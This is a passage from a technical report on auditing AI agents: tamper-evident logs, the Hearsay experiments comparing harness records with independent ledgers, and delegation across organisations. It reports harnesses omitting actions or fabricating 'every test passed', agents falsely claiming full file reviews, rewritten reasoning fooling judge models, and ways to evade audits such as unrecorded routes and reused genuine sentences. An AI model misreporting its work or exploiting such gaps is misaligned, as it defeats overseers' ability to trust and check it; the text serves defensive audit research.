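The first term covers forged signatures and hash collisions. `e_tc` is the chance that an action goes unrecorded, `e_dep` is the chance that a step used an undeclared input, and `e_clock` is the chance that the recorder's clock runs backwards. A leaked bank credential increases `e_tc`, which a stronger hash function does not reduce.

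In tests, the validator rejected all 10,000 traces in which a write had bypassed the authorisation step. But it could do so only because the writes appeared in the traces. A write made with a leaked credential and never sent to the recorder would have been missing from the traces, so the validator could not have detected it.

The buyer can make the credential condition more credible by giving the payment key to a gateway it runs itself, or by asking the bank to accept instructions only from that gateway. If the hosting firm keeps a copy of the key, the buyer again has to trust the firm.

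### Actions that nobody submits

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that hardware owners are entitled to a complete record of what AI agents do on their machines, and presents PunkGo, a program meant to provide it. PunkGo is a "kernel" in the sense that all records pass through it, but it runs as an ordinary program outside the operating system.

Its completeness claim covers every action within the agent's permissions and "energy" budget, a quota on how much the agent may do. The kernel checks the permission, works out how much energy the action needs, reserves it, checks the format, settles the amount used and appends the entry. If the action needs human approval, the kernel logs the request instead, and later the outcome. Zhang sketches a proof that each of these paths ends with an entry. In a test of 20 actions, the kernel recorded the 15 permitted ones and rejected the other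 five.

By design, the log omits actions that are rejected or lack enough energy, though an auditor might well want to know that an agent had tried five times to reach a forbidden file. Zhang replies that attempts use energy, so an agent cannot keep probing for long. But in the sequence described, the kernel rejects a forbidden action before reserving any energy, so this defence does not seem to apply to the simplest kind of probing.

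A larger gap arises because the kernel is "a *committer*, not an executor". The agent runs a command elsewhere, then submits a report with hashes of the input and output. The kernel checks the format of each hash, but not whether it matches a real input or output. If the agent sends an email and submits no report, no step in the proof fails, because the kernel never received an action to record. Arslan makes a related point about PunkGo's approval step, which holds back the record but not the action.

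Zhang also excludes an attacker with root access, meaning full control of the machine, who could stop the kernel and rebuild the log. This is reasonable for a person running an agent on a laptop, where the owner controls the machine and distrusts the agent. It isn't reasonable for the purchasing agent, because the hosting firm has root access and is the party under suspicion. Zhang suggests running the kernel in a trusted execution environment and publishing its log heads elsewhere. Those steps would protect the submitted entries, but the agent could still act without submitting an entry.

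### Numbering the entries

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for investigating systems of several agents. It assumes that the agents under investigation produce the record, so it places recorders outside their control at five points: when an agent calls a model, calls a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each recorder keeps its signing key in a trusted execution environment, numbers the entries on each channel in order, and publishes log heads continuously.

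If the tool-call channel holds entries 611 and 613 but not 612, the auditor knows that 612 existed. The system can raise an alarm as soon as 613 arrives, while the agent is still running. A hash chain alone would not reveal the omission if the operator had dropped 612 before linking it to 613.

Numbering reveals a missing entry only if the recorder assigns the number before anybody can discard the entry. An operator that controls the numbering can discard entry 612 and give its number to the next action, leaving no gap. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can catch a dishonest recorder from inside one organisation, and rely on comparison with records kept by others. A missing final entry also leaves no gap, because no number follows it.

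An action on a channel without a recorder leaves no gap in the log either. HANSARD therefore requires the firm deploying the system to sign and publish, before the system starts, a list of which channels have recorders and which are known to lack them. The list lets an auditor tell evidence that the firm never promised to collect from evidence that has gone missing. It can omit only the channels that the firm doesn't know about or doesn't admit to. Sardianos and colleagues have not built HANSARD, and they leave open whether recording at all five points is practical at production speed.

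### The last unrecorded route

Summarising such a list as a percentage can mislead. Suppose the purchasing agent has ten routes for sending data out of the server, and nine of them have a recorder. If the agent takes three hidden actions and picks a route at random for each, the chance that all three go unrecorded is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If the agent knows which route has no recorder, it can use that route for all three actions, and none will be recorded.

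Raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts the first probability from one in a thousand to one in a million. The second stays at 100% until somebody closes the last open route. A coverage figure is therefore useful for assessing bugs, which fall into gaps only by chance, but much less useful for assessing an operator with something to hide or an agent following an attacker's instructions. An agent may also find an open route by trial and error, which is a good reason to log rejected attempts.

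Checking the results of actions can reveal some that were never logged. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes comparing a defined set of objects before and after a run. Every change must match an approved and executed entry in the log, and every such entry must match a change. If the order database contains 13 new orders but the log contains only 12, the comparison reveals the unlogged order, however it was placed.

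This test covers only the chosen objects. If it compares just the first and last states, it misses an order that the agent placed and cancelled in between. It also misses leaks, because copying the buyer's price limits to a competitor changes nothing in the database. In the proposal, the agent's runtime supplies both the list of changes and the log. In a dispute with the hosting firm, the buyer would therefore want the database's owner to supply the list of changes.

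### Missing sessions and selected runs

All of these checks start from a session that somebody has declared. The hosting firm could run a second copy of the purchasing agent on Monday night and keep no log of it. Monday's daytime log might be complete, attested and witnessed, and still contain no record of the second copy.

A session may also have effects after its log closes, as when an agent finishes on Monday after scheduling an order for Tuesday. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) proposes a separate record of operations that are still open when a run ends, each with an identifier that lets someone check later whether it succeeded, failed or was cancelled. It also warns that an empty record doesn't prove that nothing is pending, because the software that captures these operations may have missed some.

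Publishing only selected trials can mislead buyers even when every log is accurate. Suppose a purchasing agent has a 10% chance of cutting a buyer's costs by 12% in a week-long trial, mostly through luck. A hosting firm that runs 30 independent trials has a 96% chance of at least one such result (1 - 0.9^30). It can publish that trial with its full log, a valid attestation and a proof of every model call. The log is complete for that trial, but the buyer cannot see the other 29.

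Session counters address both problems. Each session gets the next number from a counter that the operator cannot turn back, so a firm that shows sessions 7 and 9 has to account for session 8. K-Veritas similarly registers each experimental run on its server when the run ends, including failed and interrupted ones, and its final report gives the number of runs and how many the researcher kept. Keita and Homan acknowledge that it cannot detect runs made entirely without K-Veritas. Assigning the number at the start of a run would be safer, because a firm that disliked an early result might otherwise cut the connection before the run was registered.

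The best source of session numbers is a party the operator needs. If the buyer releases the bank credentials separately for each session, it can number the sessions, and the agent cannot pay in a session without a number. This works only if the credentials expire when the session ends.

Advance commitments are meant to counter selective reporting. Before the trials, the firm publishes how many it will run, with which model and settings, and when it will report them. If it promises 30 results and publishes one, the buyer knows that 29 are missing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that such a plan should fix because researchers could otherwise make them after seeing results, such as switching to another model version, tuning the random seed, removing runs and reporting only favourable conditions.

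The firm could still rehearse in private and commit only to a trial it expects to go well. If an outsider supplies a random seed after the commitment, the firm cannot replay a lucky run, but it can still pick an easy task. It could also register 30 one-trial plans under different names and let 29 lapse. The commitments therefore need to be in one public register, under an identity that is hard to duplicate.

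The agent's recorder can also send the regular heartbeats that Figuera suggests for outside services, to deal with silence during a session. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a heartbeat record every ten seconds distinguishes an idle agent from a stopped log, and a new connection opens only after its record is anchored. Over a ten-hour day, that interval would produce 3,600 heartbeats, more than three for each of the purchasing agent's 1,000 actions. If each heartbeat also includes the number of entries so far and the latest log head, and someone outside the firm stores it, the firm can no longer drop the day's last entries unnoticed.

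A missed heartbeat is weak evidence by itself. It leaves about 20 seconds unaccounted for, which is long enough to make a payment, but a network fault could cause the same gap. The contract has to specify how many missed heartbeats the buyer will tolerate before the firm must explain them.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) combines heartbeats with control over credentials. A separate program holds the agent's keys, signs each request to an outside service, and includes the current log head in it, so every service the agent contacts becomes a witness. An administrator can stop this program, but doing so leaves a provable gap. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, remain self-reported. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

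These remedies work best when a hidden session needs something from outside the firm. An undeclared copy of the purchasing agent cannot pay without a credential the bank accepts, and the bank's statement will list the payment. But the firm can test the agent on invented prices without involving a bank, supplier or buyer. It can run these tests on a spare machine as often as it likes, and no counter or heartbeat on the declared machine will register them.

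## Experiments comparing an agent's record with an independent one

Hashing cannot reveal an action that a harness never logged, so an auditor who suspects an omission has to compare the log with an independent record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with harnesses programmers already use. They call a record hearsay if the harness wrote all of it, because an auditor then has nothing to check it against.

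They first inspected the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They looked for a tamper-evident log that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written itself. None kept one. Three kept an audit log that preserved its old entries, but a reader still had to trust the software that wrote it. Language models scored each framework in three separate passes, and a model from another company also found none that met the standard. Human reviewers checked some of the inspection's other scores but not this one. The inspection needed public source code, so it excluded Claude Code.

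Dai and colleagues ran five of these harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) on 14 programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model, for a total of 140 runs. The team later repeated all the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

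The researchers also falsified some records. They made 115 pairs from the first 140 runs, each consisting of an original record and a copy with one alteration. They removed a message from 46 copies, changed the content of a message in 28 (a failed test might become a pass), and added an invented message to 41.

In a further test, a modified version of the aider harness falsified its record while it was still running. In 14 runs, it never recorded the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had not written, claiming that every test had passed. A hash chain over the harness's record verified on all 28 runs, because the chain had only ever covered the false record.

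### What readers can tell from the record alone

Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) read the records and answered questions about each run. Sonnet named the software fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. When the models had only the final code to read, none named it in more than 17% of runs, so the records helped them identify the fault.

The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. They had to cite passages and label each one as corroborated or as only the agent's own account. A mechanical rule also classified the passages by who had written them. Sonnet labelled 87% of its citations as corroborated, and the rule confirmed 69%. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Even the rule is lenient, because it accepts tool output that the harness recorded. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to material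 that the harness had not written.

The models also looked for alterations, as did 20 human volunteers. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided:

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged | Omissions flagged | Rewrites flagged | Inventions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
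| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| People | 36.5% | 9.6% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini had a high detection rate but also raised many false alarms. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records, 50 of them altered. At these rates, Gemini would flag about 43 of the 50, along with 396 honest records, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. About one in three of Sonnet's flags would be correct, but it would miss 26 of the 50 altered records. DeepSeek flagged omissions hardly more often than it flagged unaltered records.

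Sonnet's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When asked only what had happened, it quoted aider's invented paragraph as the agent's report in all 14 runs. It rejected all 14 records when asked whether they were faithful, but with that question it also rejected 5 of 13 honest records and missed 7 of the 14 records that lacked a reply. An invented claim can look suspicious if no test output supports it, whereas an omission may leave no visible sign in the record.

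Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, found a similar weakness with different data. In 64 cases from a simulated bank, an agent cited its sources by labels such as "in-3", and readers had to identify the record behind each label. In 28 cases the researchers had withheld a table needed to do this, so the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a source in 26 of these, and 22 of its guesses were right. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21 unsupported claims, of which 12 were right. A simple matching program answered or abstained correctly in every case.

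A test that checked only whether answers were correct would have counted those lucky guesses as successes. An auditor in the 4,800-euro dispute could make the same mistake by correctly guessing which supplier message led to the payment without having the record that connects the two. Giving the models the missing table helped a lot, but both still made errors.

### Recording at two points

A harness has to call a model and act on its environment to get anything done. Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each of these points. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. A monitor on the machine logs every process that starts and every file that changes. In later tests, it also logs each process's exit code, a number that normally indicates whether the process succeeded.

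Both recorders write to a hash-chained ledger that the harness cannot change, and a public timestamping service dates the ledger's latest entry. A separate program copies the harness's own record as it grows, which exposes any later edit to that record.

After the run, software compares the ledger with the harness's record one message at a time. A message is a piece of text from the model, the contents of a tool call, or a tool's output as the model received it. The omission check searches the harness's record for each message in the ledger, and the fabrication check searches the ledger for each message in the harness's record. The fabrication check accepts only an exact match with a single ledger entry, apart from differences in formatting, so a harness can't assemble a false message from pieces of several genuine ones.

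The modified aider shows how this works. In a run with an omission:

1. The model sends its first reply, and the proxy logs it on the way to aider.
2. Aider acts on the reply but does not write it to its own record.
3. The omission check takes the reply from the ledger, finds no match in aider's record and reports it as missing.

In a run with a fabrication:

1. The model sends its last reply, which both the proxy and aider record.
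2. As aider closes, it adds the paragraph claiming that every test passed.
3. The fabrication check looks for that paragraph in the ledger, finds nothing and reports it as unsupported.

The two checks found all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications. Neither check depends on a reader noticing anything odd. If the purchasing agent's harness had passed the supplier's cheaper offer to the model and then left it out of the log, the omission check could detect the missing entry.

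### Results on unseen records

An auditor normally has one record and no original to compare it with, so the most useful tests are those in which the software read each record alone. Dai and colleagues ran three:

| Records | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | All alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by the fabrication check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 after new exemptions |
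| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Most of the 37 false alarms in the first test came from the final tool output of a run, which goes into the record after the last call to the model. Others included error messages that aider wrote and sent to the model in its next prompt, and tool calls whose faulty formatting cline had repaired. Dai and colleagues exempted final outputs for one harness beforehand and for two more after reading the records. The lower figure of 1 in 115 is therefore partly a result of fitting the rules to the data.

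The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence, because the team fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The check raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. If those records were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3.5% at 95% confidence. But they come from repeated attempts at the same 14 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 84 independent records would be. The rules were still strict enough to raise alarms. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, the check flagged all of them.

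One result in the last row depends on a later correction. The team's preregistered scoring script could not properly read opencode's exported database and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. After the team decoded the export, the same check found all 8.

The exemption for final outputs also leaves a gap. In the 84-run test, the checks missed only one rewrite, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output. If the purchasing agent's last act of the day was a payment, the checks could also miss a change to the bank's confirmation, and the auditor would need the bank's own record.

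The omission check also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, and it was right each time. All 15 came from SWE-agent, which nobody had modified. A closer count found that its saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model had sent, across 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent rejected 21 of these because the model sent several calls at once, and 14 because they contained an argument it did not accept. It reported the rejections to the model but saved neither the calls nor the rejections. The remaining two are unexplained.

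Most of the lost calls were therefore attempts that never took effect, but an auditor may still need them. Nian and colleagues describe a case where a policy check blocks an agent's email and the agent then sends a modified version with a person's approval. If the log omits the first attempt, the auditor cannot tell a routine email from a retry designed to get around the policy.

### Reused sentences and a harness that lies to the model

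Dai and colleagues also tested the checks against an adversary that knew how they worked. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one undetectable fabrication to each of 100 records. It wrote new text in 65 attempts, and the fabrication check caught all of them. In the other 35 it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and every copy passed, because the check tested only whether the sentence was in the ledger. A harness could in the same way repeat a genuine "the supplier has confirmed" after a second order that the supplier never confirmed.

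After the first 50 attempts, the team fixed this by letting each ledger entry account for only one message, except when a harness legitimately stores a tool output twice. They told the adversary about the change before the next 50 attempts, all of which failed. However, the stricter rule flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records that the original rule had passed.

A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in the record. To test this, Dai and colleagues modified mini-SWE-agent so that whenever a task's main test failed, the harness replaced the result with a pass before the model or the record received it. The harness replaced a result in 11 of 14 runs. The proxy had logged the false result too, so comparing the record with the model traffic showed no discrepancy. The monitor on the machine had logged the real test's exit code, which contradicted the record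 in all 11 runs. There were no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

Despite the false results, the agent fixed the software in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, Sonnet correctly concluded from the harness's record alone that the fault remained, but after also reading the ledger, it wrongly concluded that the agent had fixed it. Two runs are very few, but they suggest that treating everything in an independent record as true can mislead an auditor.

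Exit codes work well for detecting this lie because test software uses them to signal failure. They would not reveal that a harness had changed a price, because the program that fetched the price would still finish successfully. To detect that, the auditor would need a receipt or a Web Proof.

All of these tests assume that the operator has not rewritten the ledger. The model company's own copies can be used to check this in part. Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each one matched the ledger byte for byte. Both checks gave the same results when run on these copies instead of the proxy's log. With cline and opencode, OpenAI returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, all of which matched. The copies were at most a day old, so an auditor working months later may find fewer. They also cover only the model traffic, so a dishonest operator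 could still alter the log of processes and files.

### Proof that something was said

Suppose the purchasing agent's model wrote "The buyer approved this payment" in a message recorded in the ledger. The auditor can be confident that the model wrote the sentence, but the ledger is no evidence that the buyer approved anything. Dai and colleagues made the same distinction in their scoring, accepting the agent's logged words as evidence of what it had said and done, but not of what had caused a fault or whether the agent had fixed it.

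This is why giving readers the ledger helped them less than one might expect. The share of Sonnet's citations that counted as corroborated under the rule rose by 5.3 percentage points on the first set of runs and fell by 1.4 points on the GPT-5.5 runs. Most of what the readers cited from the ledger was the agent's own words.

The fabrication check also does not cover the prompts that a harness writes, because neither recorder can determine their origin. A harness could therefore insert a false approval from the buyer into a prompt undetected, as it could with a Web Proof.

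An agent's final report is also its own account of what it did, and is often incomplete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the final report mentioned about one action in eleven. Summaries have to leave things out, so this figure alone does not imply dishonesty. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested something closer to dishonesty by asking agents to review every file in a collection. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

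Both studies judged the agent's report against the harness's log. That is reasonable for checking whether the model described its work accurately, but the calls missing from SWE-agent's records are a reason to test the log as well.

Reasons are harder to check than actions, because no outside recorder can observe why a model chose a supplier. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose that an agent record its intention and conclusions at each step while separate software logs its actual calls. In one example, an agent reported searching in Montreal when it had actually searched in Ashburn, and comparing the two records exposes the error. They acknowledge that the stated reasons are still self-reports, which the agent may have made up afterwards to fit its actions. They have not yet tested the design on a wide range of tasks.

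Persuasive reasons can also mislead whoever judges the record. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took 800 recorded attempts at web tasks and rewrote only the agent's reasoning, leaving its actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one case the agent clicked on 31 March instead of 30 March, but the new text claimed that it had selected the right date, and the judging model changed its verdict from failure to success. When the new text invented claims of progress, the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o judged successful rose by 27 percentage points, or by 18 points if GPT-4o was warned not to trust the agent's reasoning. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and some of the newer ones were harder to mislead.

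Stated reasons are probably most useful for finding contradictions. If the purchasing agent wrote that it had received no cheaper offer, and the ledger holds a cheaper one at 40 euros a unit, the auditor has found either a mistake or a lie. If the ledger holds no such offer, the agent's explanation is consistent with the evidence, but it may still not be the real reason for the choice.

### How far the results extend

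No other group appears to have repeated the *Hearsay* experiments, which date from September 2026 and were extended in November. The same team designed the alterations, the rules and the tests. To reduce the risk of bias, it registered its later predictions in advance, and it lists the ones that failed. Of the 59 registered predictions, 45 held as written.

All the tasks were in programming and lasted at most seven minutes. An agent that works for a whole day may summarise its earlier messages to save space, which adds a legitimate reason for the harness to write text that matches nothing in the ledger. The rules might then need more exemptions, and a dishonest harness could use any of them to hide a change.

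Other work suggests that what a recorder captures depends heavily on its position. *AgentSight* (2025), the closest earlier system, also watches an agent from outside, through the operating system and the network. *AgentLoupe* (2026) points out that AgentSight follows only the agent's own processes and those they start. If an agent scheduled a command for midnight, AgentSight would not connect the command to the agent when it ran. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found that a recorder placed only on the command line misses the tools a harness uses internally to read and edit files. It therefore added the harness's own event stream and compared the files before and after each run. The event stream adds detail, but an auditor who distrusts the harness cannot treat it as independent.

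The ledger's storage and time requirements are modest. It needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the harness's records, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the team kept every version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call, which would total roughly a second a day for the purchasing agent if each of its 1,000 daily actions needed one call. But the ledger holds the full text of every exchange, so whoever keeps it can read the buyer's prices and negotiating limits.

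Isolation is a harder requirement to meet. In the GPT-5.5 runs, each harness could connect to the network only through the proxy and could not write to the ledger under the monitor's identity. No attempt to connect elsewhere succeeded. But the operator set up this isolation, and Dai and colleagues assume the operator is honest. The buyer cannot assume the same of the hosting firm.

The buyer could take over part of the job by holding the account with the model company and running the proxy itself. The hosting firm could then use that account only through the buyer's recorder. The process and file monitor would still run on the firm's server, so the buyer would need either an attestation covering the monitor or separate records from the bank, the supplier and the price feed.

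## Carrying trust across several agents and organisations

The *Hearsay* experiments each involved one agent and one harness. In the buyer's dispute, the supplier also runs an agent, on its own machines and with its own harness and log. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the supplier's agent for 100 units delivered by Friday, and the supplier's agent books the collection through a freight company's agent. The final price of 4,800 euros includes 800 euros for express freight that the buyer never wanted. To find out which agent added the express freight, an auditor has to trace the request through all three companies' records.

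### Identity, authority and attestation

The request must include evidence that tells the freight company which agent is calling and for whom (identity), what that agent may commit its owner to (authority), and which software it is running (attestation). The company needs all three because an agent with a valid identity may lack permission to order express freight, or may have permission but be running an altered prompt.

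To identify each other's agents, companies can agree once to accept each other's keys. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes this for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never reassigns, so an identifier in an old log cannot later point to a different agent. It also signs a statement that the agent can exchange for an access token at another company's authorisation server. The other company accepts the platform's published keys once and doesn't have to register every agent.

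Authority should shrink at each step. Otsuka and colleagues state the rule that a delegation must narrow the set of permitted actions and never widen it. If `S_1`, `S_2` and `S_3` are the actions that the purchasing agent, the supplier's agent and the freight company's agent may take for the buyer, the auditor checks that

`S_3 ⊆ S_2 ⊆ S_1`

For example, the buyer lets the purchasing agent spend 5,000 euros before 18:00. The purchasing agent lets the supplier's agent add up to 300 euros for standard freight before 17:00. The supplier's agent can authorise a standard collection for 250 euros. If it authorises an express collection for 800 euros, the auditor can see that the supplier's agent broke the rule.

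This check does not cap the combined charges, so somebody has to keep a running total. For example, the supplier's agent could authorise four freight companies to charge 250 euros each, and every delegation would pass although together they come to 1,000 euros.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a program that checks a chain of delegations from preserved evidence, without contacting any of the companies involved. It tests whether each delegation names the right next party, stays within the previous one's limits, was valid at the time and applies to the message in question. In the paper's main diagnostic test, which used invented healthcare cases, the program rejected all 17 faulty sets of evidence. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no deployed standard covers the verification of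 a chain of several delegations, although OAuth, the usual system for granting software limited access, handles a single delegation well.

### Why two successful checks do not cover a third agent

Suppose the purchasing agent has verified an attestation from the supplier's agent, which has verified one from the freight company's agent. These checks don't give the buyer enough evidence to trust the freight company's agent, because the purchasing agent established only which program the supplier was running, not which freight agents that program accepts. The supplier might accept any genuine AMD or Intel machine, whatever software it runs, while the buyer would accept only one particular harness. The supplier may also have checked the freight agent before the freight company loaded a new tool list, or checked one machine and then sent the booking to another.

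Forough and colleagues describe this as one of the more basic open problems. Whether the buyer can trust the third agent depends on what each attestation claims, how the delegation works, and whether the middle agent is authorised to vouch for others. They found no complete method for combining these factors with freshness, revocation and the limits of each delegation.

As a partial remedy, the freight company's machine could sign its evidence together with the buyer's nonce and send it back along the chain, so that the buyer makes the comparison. The buyer then doesn't have to rely on the supplier's judgement, but does learn which freight company the supplier uses, which the supplier may want to keep private.

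Alternatively, the supplier's program could refuse to call any agent whose measurements are not on a list the buyer has approved. If the buyer has reviewed that program and its attestation is sound, the buyer knows the rule was in force. The program must also tie each check to the connection it then uses, or the booking could go to a machine that had not passed the check. Omega, the attested platform for cloud agents, provides part of what is needed. According to Forough and colleagues, its agents include their attested identity in the messages they send, so other agents can check it before cooperating.

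### An architecture for auditing delegation

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example much like the buyer's dispute. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which agent was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

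In their design, each party records its own conduct, using four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | Example from the buyer's order |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents | The buyer asks for 100 units by Friday |
| Action | A call, at the point where it takes effect | The freight company books an express collection |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and within what limits | The purchasing agent allows 300 euros for standard freight |
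| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions, such as a new grant or a revocation | The buyer raises the freight limit |

An "audit context" travels with each request and connects the records. It contains an identifier for the whole task, an identifier for the event that led to this request, the acting agent, the party it acts for, and the list of those who have delegated so far. An agent can send the context in the headers of a web request or inside an access token. When the freight company's agent receives the booking, it copies the task identifier into its own record and names the supplier's request as the parent. The auditor can then rebuild the sequence by searching all three companies' records for that identifier, even though no central party watched it.

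A record can carry an attestation of the software that wrote it and a proof that a transparency log holds it, but both are optional. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider a single verifier or log insufficient if an attacker might take it over, and in that case they recommend registering records with several logs and checking that they agree.

Agents can also send records to each other's stores over the connection they already use. This needs no outside service, but each store then belongs to a party with an interest in the result. It still helps the buyer, because the hosting firm cannot delete the supplier's copy of a record.

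According to the draft, it cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. An agent could also assign a new task identifier halfway through, which would separate the later records from the buyer's request. The context also reduces privacy, because the freight company can see from it which parties took part earlier and roughly how large the task is. A company can replace the list of earlier parties with an opaque identifier, but the auditor then needs somebody to reveal what it stands for.

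The latest version dates from 7 September 2026. It is the two authors' own proposal, without IETF endorsement, and its field names are placeholders.

### What an audit record must contain, and what counts as approval

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), the set of functions that establish who an agent is and what it may do. The IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the proposal by September and replaced it with its own draft, which is still unfinished and creates no legal duty.

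AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to contain at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the decision on it
- the time and an identifier that links related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other remedy, with its cause

Zhao, citing the working group's version, points out that this minimum omits the details of the action. A record could show that the authorisation server allowed a payment at 14:05 without giving the amount or payee. For the buyer's dispute, the contract should therefore also require those details.

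AIMS also states that confirmations in a chat window, like the one in Zhao's email case, "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent has to tie them to a permission from the authorisation server. The server might send a notification to the buyer's phone and issue the permission only after the buyer approves it there.

The difference matters because the hosting firm's harness controls the chat window and could show the buyer 480 euros while instructing the bank to pay 4,800.

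Approving every action by phone would be too slow. Otsuka and colleagues argue that phone approval cannot keep up with autonomous agents, and Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing protocol poorly suits approvals needed mid-task. The buyer could reserve phone approvals for payments above 2,000 euros.

### Tying the logs together

The identifier of the parent event is only a label. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples it is a short code such as `int-001`, and the hosting firm could rewrite the entry without changing its code. Adding the hash of the parent entry prevents this. If the companies also exchange signed log heads, the order would leave these traces:

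1. The hosting firm's harness writes the order as entry 700 and signs the new log head. It sends the supplier the order, the hash of entry 700 and the signed head.
2. The supplier's harness checks the signature and writes entry 88, which contains the order, the hash of entry 700 and the firm's log head. It returns its own signed head, which the firm stores in entry 701.
3. The supplier's agent decides to book freight. Its harness writes the request as entry 89, with the hash of entry 88 as the parent, and sends it to the freight company with a new signed head.
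4. The freight company's harness writes entry 31, which contains the booking, the hash of entry 89 and the supplier's log head.

In PeerReview, machines exchange signed hashes in a similar way. The parent hashes also show which event led to which, so the auditor can trace the express booking back to the buyer's order.

If the hosting firm later changes entry 700, the entry's hash no longer matches the one in the supplier's log. If the supplier also rewrites its log, its new head no longer matches the one in the freight company's log. All three would have to collude to hide the change, and a witness that had stored only the freight company's latest head could still expose them, because that head indirectly commits to the other two logs.

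*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a related design in which each event carries its author's signature and a pointer to the previous event. A separate server checks the events against signed heads from several Merkle logs before passing the evidence to an outside auditor.

The reference has to identify one specific event. Alshammari and Bahsi tested this with an insurance claim that referred to a medical result. They left the claim unchanged but replaced the result with an earlier, genuine one from the same case and examination. Their program rejected the replacement because it did not match the reference the claimant had signed. Similarly, the supplier could not use a genuine request from last month to justify the express booking.

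Tied logs protect only the entries the companies had written when they last exchanged log heads. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends that each participant sign the record of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the participant to that version of events but doesn't prove that the record is true.

### A message that appears in only one log

Suppose the hosting firm's log shows that at 14:05 the purchasing agent told the supplier's agent not to use express freight, but the supplier's log contains no such message. The firm may have invented the message, the supplier may have discarded it, or the network may have lost it. The firm's signature doesn't show which happened, because the firm could sign a message and even enter it in a public log without ever sending it. Alshammari and Bahsi therefore accept only an acknowledgement signed by the receiver as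 proof of receipt, not a log entry or a web server's status code.

The auditor's conclusion depends on which signatures exist:

| Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The firm's log has the message, but there is no acknowledgement | Undecided |
| The firm also has the supplier's signed acknowledgement of that message | The supplier received it and left it out of its log |
| The supplier's log has a message signed by the firm, and the firm's log lacks it | The firm wrote it and left it out of its log |
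| The supplier's log has an unsigned message that the firm's log lacks | Undecided |

The two firm conclusions assume that nobody has stolen a signing key. The acknowledgement must also include the message's hash, or the supplier could claim to have acknowledged a different message. Even then, it proves only that the supplier's system received the message, not that its agent took it into account.

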